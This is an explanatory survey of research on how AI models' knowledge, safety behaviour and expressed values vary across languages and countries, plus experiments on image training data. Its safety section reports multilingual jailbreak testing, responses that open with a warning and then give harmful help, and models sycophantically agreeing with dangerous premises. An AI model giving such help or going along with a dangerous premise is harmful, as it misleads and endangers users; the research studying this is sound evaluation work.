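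These scores do not closely follow the amount of text in each language. GPT-4.1 scored 64% on the Philippines in Tagalog, which makes up a tiny share of Common Crawl, compared with 62% on Sweden in Swedish and 53% on Ecuador in Spanish. English text about the Philippines may partly explain the Tagalog score.

In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) also held language fixed, but they tested models on tweets instead of questions. They collected English tweets from within 25 km of 927 airports. To keep the topics similar, they built each sample from one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "family" and "money". They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

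Samples from the United States and the United Kingdom had some of the lowest perplexities, and many of the highest were from India and Southeast Asia. The pattern was very similar for the OPT and BLOOM model families and for most model sizes. Perplexity also varied within countries, far more in India and Indonesia than in Britain. But Argentina, Spain and Mongolia had lower perplexities than Australia, where most people speak English as a first language. The people who tweet in English near a Mongolian airport may be travellers or unusually international residents, so low perplexity there does not mean that the models suit Mongolians in general. High perplexity can come from unfamiliar place names as well as unfamiliar grammar.

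### How the marking affects the gap

Short answers are hard to mark automatically. The competition's program looked for matching words, allowing for different word forms, but one team found it too strict in Persian. When people marked the same answers, the team's system scored 18 points higher. Such errors are more likely in languages with many word endings, so some of the measured gap between English and Persian comes from the marking program.

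The questions also fit some places better than others. In the original BLEnD, an average of 1.9 people per question in northern Nigeria did not know the answer, compared with 0.4 in South Korea. Myung and colleagues replaced these responses and dropped questions that too many people could not answer, but a question that many locals find hard is probably harder for a model too. Five people, sometimes from the same town, also cannot provide every correct answer for a large country.

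The gap can be much smaller on multiple-choice questions. When tested in English, GPT-4.1 scored 85% on multiple-choice questions about Morocco, about twice its short-answer score. It scored 90% on Australia and 99% on Bulgaria. Bulgaria's higher score may reflect easier options rather than better knowledge, because the wrong options came from other countries' answers, and a Bulgarian answer may be easier to tell from a Korean one than an Australian answer from a British one.

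### Languages with little text

BLEnD includes only two Sub-Saharan African languages, Amharic and Hausa. *AfroBench* (2023) tests language models on 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task, from labelling text to mathematics. It reports large performance gaps between English and African languages on most tasks, and finds that performance varies with the amount of text available in a language.

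*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) used a smaller version with 14 languages and seven tasks. Every model scored higher in English than its average across the African languages, but some gaps were small. Google's Gemini 2.0, a model from before 2026, identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation was harder than the other six tasks, because the model has to write in the language as well as understand it.

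Results for Amharic depend heavily on the task. A model can label a text's topic with only a rough understanding of it, perhaps from a few familiar words. *Uhura* (2024) tested models on school science and on questions that invite common misconceptions, both translated into six African languages. Models did consistently worse than in English, and Amharic was among the weakest languages. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model labels topics almost as well in Amharic as in English, even if it gives an Ethiopian pupil much worse help with a science question than it would in English.

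*Where Are We?* (2025) introduced Sahara, the benchmark with the widest coverage, which has data in 517 African languages from 50 of the continent's 54 countries, in five scripts. Sahara combines existing public datasets, so a language with only one suitable dataset gets only one kind of test. Its public leaderboard accepts only models that anyone can download from Hugging Face, which excludes the leading closed models. A language's inclusion in a benchmark does not show how well a particular model works in that language, however many languages the benchmark covers.

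Tests that use clean, standard text can also overstate how well models work in practice. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models did worse on messages in Indian languages when they were written in Latin letters, as many people write them on their phones. They also review work in which models failed reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that the same models had reliably solved in standard English.

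### Are the gaps closing?

For some widely spoken languages, the remaining gap is small. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on everyday life in France when tested in French, close to its 80% on the United States in English. It scored 81% on Singapore in Mandarin. But the gap was still large for Ethiopia in Amharic (35%), northern Nigeria in Hausa (32%), Sri Lanka in Tamil (39%) and Morocco in Arabic (31%).

It is harder to say how quickly these gaps are shrinking. GPT-4's best and worst scores on the original BLEnD were 57 points apart, while GPT-4.1 scored 48 points lower on questions in Hausa about northern Nigeria than on questions about the United States. The second gap may be smaller for reasons other than progress. The two tests used different prompts, and BLEnD's questions and answers had been public since 2024, so GPT-4.1 could have trained on them.

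One team in the competition combined a newer model, GPT-5.2, with a program that searched a collection of reference material. The system scored 100% on the original questions about China and 98% on those about Ethiopia. On the new questions and answers, it averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 without search. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had fine-tuned some recent models on the older version of BLEnD. The team's reference material might also have contained the answers. Either way, the 98% score is not evidence that the model had learned about daily life in Ethiopia.

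The new data should be a fairer test of progress, and results on it were mixed. The GPT-5.2 system scored higher than GPT-4.1 on Ireland in Irish (49% against 41%), the Basque Country in Basque (56% against 46%) and Ecuador in Spanish (70% against 53%). It scored about the same on Morocco in Arabic (32% against 31%) and slightly lower on Sri Lanka in Tamil (36% against 39%). Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may score higher.

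### When a gap has little to do with training data

Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026), in *EuraGovExam*, collected more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions from civil service exams in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and India, and from the European Union's official sample questions. They gave 28 models a picture of each question and no other text, apart from an instruction on how to format the answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1% on Taiwan's questions and 31.3% on Japan's. (Another table in the paper gives 97.5% and 29.6%.)

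Other models' scores on the same questions make it unlikely that Gemini 3 Pro had too little Japanese training data.

| Model | Taiwan | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 87.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.3% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1% | 31.3% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 73.3% | 7.1% | 13.0% |

Google's older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 88% of the Japanese questions correctly, and Google is unlikely to have removed most of its Japanese data between the two versions. Kim and colleagues blame the layout of the Japanese pages, which can have vertical text, a mixture of scripts and small pronunciation guides beside the characters. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 handled the same pages.

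Random guessing would get about 24% of the whole test right, so a model that scores as low as 7% is probably failing to give answers that the marking program can read. The program marked missing or wrongly formatted answers as incorrect and limited the length of every response. A model that ran out of space before stating its answer would lose the point even if its reasoning was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's low score on Japan may have the same cause, although Kim and colleagues did not test this.

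Even without such failures, comparing these exams could not isolate the effect of training data, because each government writes its own questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty and mix of subjects differ. India supplied 12.7% of the questions but 30 of the 50 that every model got wrong, and those questions may have been harder for people as well. The test is useful to someone who wants a model to read Japanese government documents, since a failure matters to that person whatever its cause, but it is much weaker evidence about why the model failed.

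### Translated tests and secret data

Translating one set of questions into many languages keeps the subject matter constant, which avoids the main problem with national exams. But a mistranslated question can be impossible to answer, and mistranslations are more likely in languages with few professional translators. A model may also have seen the English original during training, which would raise its English score and make the gap between English and other languages look larger than it is.

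Translating a test also leaves its content tied to the place it came from. MMLU, one of the best-known tests of language models, has 15,908 questions in English on 57 subjects, including law and history. A question about American law is still about American law when it is translated into Swahili. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) addresses both the cultural and the linguistic biases of multilingual tests. A high score on a translated test can show that a model understands Swahili, but it is little evidence that the model can answer the questions a Tanzanian would ask. BLEnD avoids this problem by collecting new answers in every place, but its questions may be harder in some places than in others.

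Any of these gaps is harder to explain when the training data is secret, because researchers cannot count how often Ethiopia appears in it, check whether test questions leaked into it, or rule out a difference in fine-tuning. Dunn and colleagues did not know where the text used to train OPT and BLOOM came from, so they proposed inferring its likely geography from the models' perplexities. That is a reasonable way to form a guess, but if low scores are the only evidence that a place was missing from the data, its absence is not an independent explanation of those scores.

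## Tests of safety behaviour and expressed values across languages

Developers teach refusals, caution and tone mainly in fine-tuning, through example answers and the judgements of human raters. These come from fewer languages and countries than the pretraining text, so the gaps in a model's behaviour may differ from the gaps in its knowledge.

### Where a model's caution comes from

Developers commonly have raters choose the best of several answers to the same request, then train the model to favour that kind of answer. If nobody rates answers in Khmer, the model has to apply what it learned from other languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource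 ones.

Safety research also concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap in coverage between English and other languages, including languages with plenty of data. Researchers who studied only English often failed to mention it.

The available figures on where raters live are old. A 2018 study cited by Mihalcea and colleagues found that 75% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, were in the United States and 16% were in India. Developers who hire their own raters may have a different mix. In 2022, OpenAI reported a small survey of contractors who worked on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. But OpenAI wrote the contractors' instructions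 and selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers, so a rater's nationality is a poor guide to whose standards a model learns.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a paragraph on the workers who compare answers and test safety, but it names no countries. Anthropic also trains its models to follow a set of written principles it calls a constitution. This doesn't remove the problem, because particular people write the principles too. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, argues that the resulting models may reflect those people's cultural perspectives.

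How well English safety training protects users of other languages depends partly on whether a model represents harm the same way in each language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examined a Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many distinct features. In one layer, none of the top five features for harm in English were among the top five in Hindi. Their directions were also almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.02, where 1 would mean identical. The two languages may overlap more in other layers.

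*MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three small open models favoured safe answers over unsafe ones. The preference was weaker in lower-resource languages, and a weaker preference tended to go with more unsafe answers. The test used 100 English examples translated with Google Translate, so poor translations may account for some of the difference.

### The joint test by national institutes

In 2025, AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*.

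1. The institutes chose 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, meaning attempts to make a model ignore its rules, and 148 concerned privacy. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each.
2. People and machines translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results.
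3. Singapore's institute gave the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open models from 2024.
4. A third model graded the responses. Human annotators then graded them too, and their judgement decided the published scores.

A response was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Most other languages lagged slightly behind English, and none by more than about 10–15%. Mandarin and Japanese were among those that lagged, so the problem also affected languages with plenty of data.

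The gap between English and other languages depended on the type of harm. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in three languages at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, scoring about 8% below the best-performing language for one model and 14% below for the other. The two models' scores also differed from each other, by up to 31 percentage points within a category in Kiswahili, which is more than the overall gap between English and any other language.

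Jailbreaks made up more than a third of the prompts, so they strongly affect any overall score. The Canadian team translated only part of the test into Cantonese, leaving out the jailbreaks, which were the hardest category. It found unacceptable responses about as often in Cantonese as in English, but because of that omission, the result doesn't show that Cantonese is better protected than Japanese.

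The Cantonese test also showed that a prompt's meaning can vary from place to place. The team wrote the prompts in the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the responses by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under those rules, some prompts no longer tested malicious use. The Frontier Model Forum says severity also varies by place, since a response that poses little risk in one country may be dangerous in another with weaker controls on biological materials.

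Vij and colleagues describe their findings as indicative. Most languages had few annotators, and the published results come from a single run in each.

### Automatic graders

Human grading is slow, so most safety tests use a language model to grade responses. In the joint test, the model's grades differed from the human annotators' on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. The Japanese figure is larger than the measured gap between English and any other language, so a test graded only by the model could easily have got the size of the gap wrong, or even its direction.

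The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. The grader often accepted these responses because of the warning, which made the models look safer than they were.

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) found the same leniency in an earlier comparison. GPT-4 and paid native speakers graded responses in six languages from four versions of a model.

| Version of the model | Harmful, according to GPT-4 | Harmful, according to people |
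|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| Trained on example answers | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| Trained on preferences only | 22.3% | 38.3% |
| Trained on examples, then preferences | 14.4% | 30.5% |

GPT-4 ranked the four versions in the same order as people, so it could have helped a developer choose between them. But it found only about half as much harm as people did. Comparing languages is harder than comparing versions, because the grader has to be equally lenient in every language.

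Newer graders do better, though the checks on them vary in quality. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a South Asian benchmark, 18 bilingual annotators checked GPT-4o's grades on 3,000 responses. Agreement averaged 0.63 across languages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 93–97% of safe-or-unsafe judgements. But native speakers read the responses in only three of the non-English languages, and the checkers relied on Google Translate for the others.

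A test that counts only refusals can miss harm even if its grader is reliable. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that such tests overlook models that go along with a user's dangerous premise. For example, a model might agree with someone who mistakenly believes that two medicines are safe to combine, even though the person never made a request the model should refuse.

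### English is not always the safest language

Early tests found that models were safer in English, as *All Languages Matter* (2023) reported for ChatGPT and Llama 2. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found a more complicated pattern. They gave 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, to 61 model configurations from five developers. They repeated every request ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million responses.

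A raw failure rate mixes several causes, so they separated these with a method from educational testing, where researchers estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers:

probability of a safe response = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in this language than in English. In the second, β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all models, and τ is any difficulty specific to this request in this language, such as a mistranslation. The multiplier α is high for requests that sharply separate safer models from less safe ones.

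Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. In the Grok versions without step-by-step reasoning, 35.4% of responses were unsafe in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Failure to understand the Bengali requests explains little of this difference. A check found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. GPT models and most Claude models were safer in English, as expected.

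Most of the 22 configurations are the same few models run with different randomness settings, so they represent fewer than 22 independent cases. The reversal did appear again on a second set of requests, in 22 of 53 configurations, including eight GPT configurations. A shortage of Bengali safety data cannot explain why a model is safer in Bengali, but weak English safeguards might. If so, the size of the language gap reflects how well a developer protected English as much as how far it neglected other languages.

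Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. Responses also varied more between attempts in low-resource languages, so single-run tests, like most of those in the joint exercise, are least reliable in these languages.

### What developers report

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, now include some multilingual safety results. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, on harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without product instructions, 94.67% of the responses to harmful requests were harmless, compared with 99.53% with the instructions used on Anthropic's website. The model refused almost no harmless requests in either setting.

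These percentages pool all seven languages, so a poor result in one language could be hidden. If each language had the same number of requests and every failure were in one language, the harmless rate in that language would be about 63% without product instructions and 97% with them. The true spread is probably much narrower. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages. But all seven are major languages with plenty of text, so the results are weak evidence of how the models behave in Amharic or Khmer.

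The large effect of product instructions also matters for interpreting the other tests, because people normally use a model together with its instructions and any separate filters. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately and reporting results by language.

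### Whose opinions a model expresses

Most conversations with AI models involve no dangerous request, but many involve a judgement about family, work, religion or politics. Researchers first measured these judgements by asking models questions from opinion polls.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international polls, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, *P*, with the shares of people in a country who chose them, *Q*:

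similarity = 1 − √(½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*))

Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They then averaged the similarity over all questions. With logarithms to base 2, the score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose 60% of a country answers yes to a question and 40% no:

| Model's probabilities (yes / no) | Similarity |
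|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 1.00 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.91 |
| 40 / 60 | 0.83 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.51 |

A model that always gives the majority's answer scores worst, below one that leans towards the minority's. A model therefore scores better when its answers are as divided as the country's, and a low score may only mean that its answers vary too little.

Durmus and colleagues compared an Anthropic model's answers to a set of questions with those of people in different countries. When asked directly, the model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked how someone from a particular country would answer, its answers moved towards those of people in that country, but some relied on harmful stereotypes. Translating the questions did not necessarily bring the model's answers closest to those of people who speak the language.

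*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with World Values Survey data from 65 countries. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. This essentially shows that GPT answered roughly as Americans do. The measure of cultural distance also comes from the World Values Survey, so a strong correlation is expected for any respondent who answers that way.

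Both results concern models now several generations old, but later models showed a similar lean. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), whose chart The Argument reproduced, tested five OpenAI models up to GPT-4o. All five gave answers like those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, with high scores for secular values and self-expression. Naming a country in the prompt brought the newer models' answers closer to those of its people in 71–81% of cases.

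Changing the language can also shift a model's answers in a recognisable direction. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* describes research in which models' answers to the same prompts differed by language on two scales from cultural psychology, one contrasting independence with interdependence and the other analytic with holistic thinking.

### Survey answers and real conversations

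One objection to the survey results is that a model may have no stable opinion to measure. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models' answers to a political questionnaire changed with the wording and when the models could answer freely instead of picking an option. A lean that appears under only one wording is weak evidence of a model's opinions. Researchers can reduce the problem by varying the wording or by turning survey items into requests for advice. Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 55 World Values Survey items, both as survey questions and as requests for advice.

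Even if a model answers questions about values consistently, its answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. Few people ask a chatbot whether children should obey their parents, but many ask what to do about an argument with their mother. In 2025, Huang, Durmus and colleagues therefore studied real use, extracting 3,307 distinct values, such as honesty and encouragement, from Claude models' responses in hundreds of thousands of conversations.

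Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, applied this approach to 20 languages. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations with three Claude models, about 5,000 for each model in each language. Claude labelled which of 339 broader values each response expressed. The researchers then reduced the labels to four scales, such as warmth versus rigour, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

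Responses were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, with more corrections and challenges to assumptions. They were also most cautious in English and most deferential to what the user wanted in Arabic. Two people with the same business plan could therefore form different impressions of it if one asked in Hindi and the other in Russian.

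This is better evidence of behaviour than a survey, but the four scales capture only 15% of the variation in values. Like any automatic grader, Claude may also mislabel responses, for example by labelling ordinary Arabic courtesy as warmth. Anthropic suspects that the amount and type of training data in each language contribute to the differences between languages, but has not tested this.

Closeness to a country's survey answers is a poor target for training. In some countries, most survey respondents say homosexuality is never justifiable, and a model trained to match them would repeat that view to gay users there. National averages also hide disagreement within a country, and a user may be asking because they disagree with their neighbours.

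It is still useful as a diagnosis. Even a model that nobody has tuned to any country will be closer to some countries than to others, and its users can't account for that lean unless someone measures it. Differences in tone raise the same question of what to aim for. Hindi speakers may prefer a warmer reply, or they may be getting less candid advice than English speakers. Anthropic says it does not know how much of the variation is desirable, and that deciding would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers.

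### Widening the pool of raters

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. Unlike most preference datasets, PRISM links each rating to the background of the person who gave it. People from different backgrounds raised different topics, and the ranking of the models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. But the conversations were almost all in English, so PRISM widened the range of countries much more than the range of languages.

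Recruiting more varied raters has little effect if they all choose between similar answers. If someone asks whether to take a job far from home and every candidate answer recommends following personal ambition, a rater who would put family first can only pick the best-written version of advice they disagree with. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models did.

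To fix this, the researchers prompted a model to write candidate answers that deliberately differed in the values they expressed. Training methods learned people's differing preferences much better from these answers than from ordinary ones. The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by about 3,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It covers more languages than PRISM but far fewer countries, none of them in Africa.

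## Experiments that change the make-up of image data

Anthropic suspects that training data explains some of the differences in tone between languages, but tests of finished models can't show whether it does. To find out, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training data. Any difference in accuracy too large to be chance must then come from the data.

The models also need equal amounts of computation, because longer training usually improves a model. If a developer adds a million photographs from Africa and also trains for longer, either change could explain a better result. Researchers therefore fix the number of examples each model processes, so that every added photograph replaces another and the experiment measures whether the exchange helped. Because training starts from random numbers, careful researchers also train several copies on each dataset to see how much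 the results vary by chance.

Even a matched experiment shows only the combined effect of everything the researchers changed. For example, discarding every image with a non-English caption removes languages from a dataset, but it also removes photographs of places where people write in those languages.

### Keeping only English captions

Three of the four main experiments here use models that learn to match images with captions. One half of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists similar for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar for an image and another image's caption. One design, SigLIP, gives each image-text pair a matching score *s*. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) if the two belong together and log(1 + eˢ) if they don't. To label a photograph, the model scores it against the name of every possible object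 and picks the name with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples for the task.

Developers of such models have usually kept only English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured what this costs, using WebLI, Google's private collection of images and text from the web. They made three datasets:

- **English only:** the images with English captions.
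- **Global:** all the images, with captions in their original languages.
- **Global, translated:** the same images as in the global dataset, with every caption machine-translated into English.

The researchers trained three copies of a SigLIP model on each dataset, and each copy processed 10 billion image–caption pairs. Each run took about three days on 256 of Google's chips.

| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
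|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding a photograph's caption (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

All differences between the first and last columns are statistically significant. Landmark recognition improved the most. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. The photographs in ImageNet and COCO come mostly from Western countries, and a developer who looked only at results on those two datasets would have concluded that the English filter was an improvement.

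On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in homes with incomes up to $200 a month and 62.4% in homes above $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap was 27.4 points for the model trained on the translated global data. Some of this narrowing may come from lower accuracy on richer homes, since accuracy fell on photographs from North America and Europe. The result is still direct evidence that a common filtering rule widens the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes.

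The last two columns use the same images, so the differences between them come from the captions. Translation probably helped because the test labels were in English. Pouget and colleagues also tested the image half of each model alone by training a simple classifier on its output to guess which country a photograph came from. With up to 25 example photographs per country from GeoDE, the classifier was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only model, 37.1% with the global model and 36.5% with the translated one. Both models trained on global images had therefore learned much more about how countries look, whether or not their captions were translated.

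Removing the filter raised accuracy on MaRVL images chosen by speakers of Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin, but hardly changed it on those chosen by speakers of Tamil and Swahili. Keeping every caption adds little for Swahili speakers if the web has few Swahili captions.

The models did not differ significantly on another test, in which they matched captions in English, or translated into English, to photographs from 36 language regions. Pouget and colleagues examined the photographs and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the non-Western ones. Of the 100 photographs from the Arab world, 12 showed cars. A test can therefore include many languages and still be a poor measure of how well a model recognises life where people speak them.

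### Global data first, English data last

Pouget and colleagues looked for ways to keep the benefits of global data without losing accuracy on ImageNet. One is to pretrain on the translated global data and then fine-tune briefly on the English-only data. Another is to mix the two datasets throughout training, which gives English captions extra weight.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
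| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Global, translated | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Global, then English for the last sixth of training | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| Equal mix of the two throughout | 48.3% | 69.7% |
| English, then global for the last sixth of training | 46.2% | 68.5% |

English fine-tuning restored the ImageNet score but kept only about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. Those 2 points represent about 32 of the test's 1,542 photographs. With longer English fine-tuning, as little as half a point of the gain remained. The equal mix kept 4.5 points and lost less than one point on ImageNet, so it looks like the better compromise for a developer starting from scratch. For a developer who already has a global model, fine-tuning takes far less computation. Pouget and colleagues found that 50,000 steps, less than a twelfth of a full training run, were often enough.

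The data used last in training had a large effect. When the researchers trained on English data and switched to global data for the final third, landmark accuracy reached 49.2%, about the same as with global data throughout, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 68.4%. A developer could therefore undo much of the benefit of varied pretraining data by fine-tuning on narrow data, and an audit of the pretraining data alone would not detect the loss.

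Fine-tuning on deliberately chosen material may involve less of a trade-off. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on CultureVerse, a collection of 19,682 cultural concepts from 188 countries. The models' cultural understanding improved without a loss in general performance.

### When non-English images also help English tests

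More varied data does not always lower ImageNet scores. For *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues started with 128 million image–caption pairs from Common Crawl, about a third of which had English captions. Developers usually filter such collections with a model that scores how well each caption fits its image. Most of the best-scoring pairs had English captions, partly because these models tend to favour English.

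Nguyen and colleagues translated every caption into English and scored the image-caption pairs again. Most of the best-scoring pairs now had captions translated from other languages. The researchers then trained a model on each of several selections of pairs, using the same model design and number of training steps each time.

| Training data | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
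|---|---|---|---|
| Best pairs with English captions only | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Best pairs, original captions | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| The same images, captions translated | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Best pairs after translation | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Best pairs from before and after translation, together | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

Translating the captions without choosing new images (third row) made the model worse, perhaps because the translations contained errors. The improvement came from selecting images again after translation, which changed about a third of them. These images differ only moderately from those with English captions. A simple classifier could tell which kind of caption an image had 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

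A separate experiment compared the best 30% of pairs before translation with the best 30% after it. With the second set, accuracy on GeoDE rose in every region, by 4.2 points on average. Africa gained the most, at 5.5 points, followed by Europe. African languages supplied only a small part of the new training set, so much of Africa's gain probably came from photographs taken elsewhere. This fits the part of the group scaling law in which data from any group can reduce a given group's error.

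Including non-English data raised ImageNet accuracy in Nguyen's experiment but lowered it in Pouget's, probably because their collections differ so much in size. Nguyen's English-only selection had just 16 million pairs, so good images from elsewhere filled a shortage. WebLI has billions of pairs, and a developer who discards the non-English ones still has plenty left. Each non-English pair then takes the place of an English one that would have been more useful for ImageNet. If this is right, the effect of variety on Western test scores depends on how much Western data the developer could have used instead.

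Captions in more languages cannot supply information that people everywhere leave out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) took a model from Nguyen and colleagues' study and tested it on kinds of reasoning that captions rarely spell out. The model did worse than one of the same design trained on English captions from LAION. The researchers conclude that speakers of all languages omit this information. But LAION is a much larger collection, so the comparison was not matched.

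### Ten times as many images

The studies so far changed which images a model learned from. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) kept the mix the same and changed the number of different images. They collected 100 billion image–text pairs from the web with no language filter, then drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, which meant one pass through the largest dataset, ten through the middle one and a hundred through the smallest.

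A random sample has nearly the same proportions as the full collection, but fewer examples of rare groups. Telugu, a language of southern India, accounted for 0.036% of the pages, or about 3.6 million pairs in the 10-billion-pair dataset and 36 million in the full one.

Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference to results on the standard tests. The largest model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.4% to 75.1%, and its accuracy at finding COCO captions fell slightly. But results on tests of cultural diversity improved significantly. The medium-sized model's accuracy at guessing which country a Dollar Street photograph came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The largest model found the right Telugu caption for a photograph 34.7% of the time, up from 26.9%.

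The models improved much less at recognising the objects in those homes. The largest model gained 1.2 points on Dollar Street objects, the smallest gained 0.3 and the medium-sized one lost 0.9. The gap between the richest and poorest homes did not close either. It went from 33.0 to 32.1 points for the largest model, from 29.8 to 30.4 for the medium-sized one and from 29.9 to 29.0 for the smallest.

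Most of the gain on images from Wang and colleagues' larger dataset was in locating photographs, though they describe the dataset as important for inclusive models. A model that can tell a photograph is from Burundi benefits a family there little if it can't recognise their stove. The extra data also brought no consistent gains when the researchers built the medium-sized image model into a system that answers questions about pictures, although few of those questions tested cultural knowledge.

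### Quality filters and rare languages

Audits show that quality filters can remove some groups' text more often than others', but only retraining can show how filtering affects the finished model. Wang and colleagues compared three datasets of 5 billion image–caption pairs. The first was a random sample of pairs with English captions. The second contained the English pairs whose captions best fitted their images, as scored by CLIP, a widely used image–text model. They selected the third with their own filter, which they trained on unfiltered web data in many languages.

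| How the pairs were chosen | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street objects | Dollar Street countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.7% | 55.8% | 50.6% | 27.5% |
| By CLIP | 76.1% | 53.6% | 48.6% | 17.2% |
| By the researchers' own filter | 73.6% | 29.8% | 52.9% | 12.2% |

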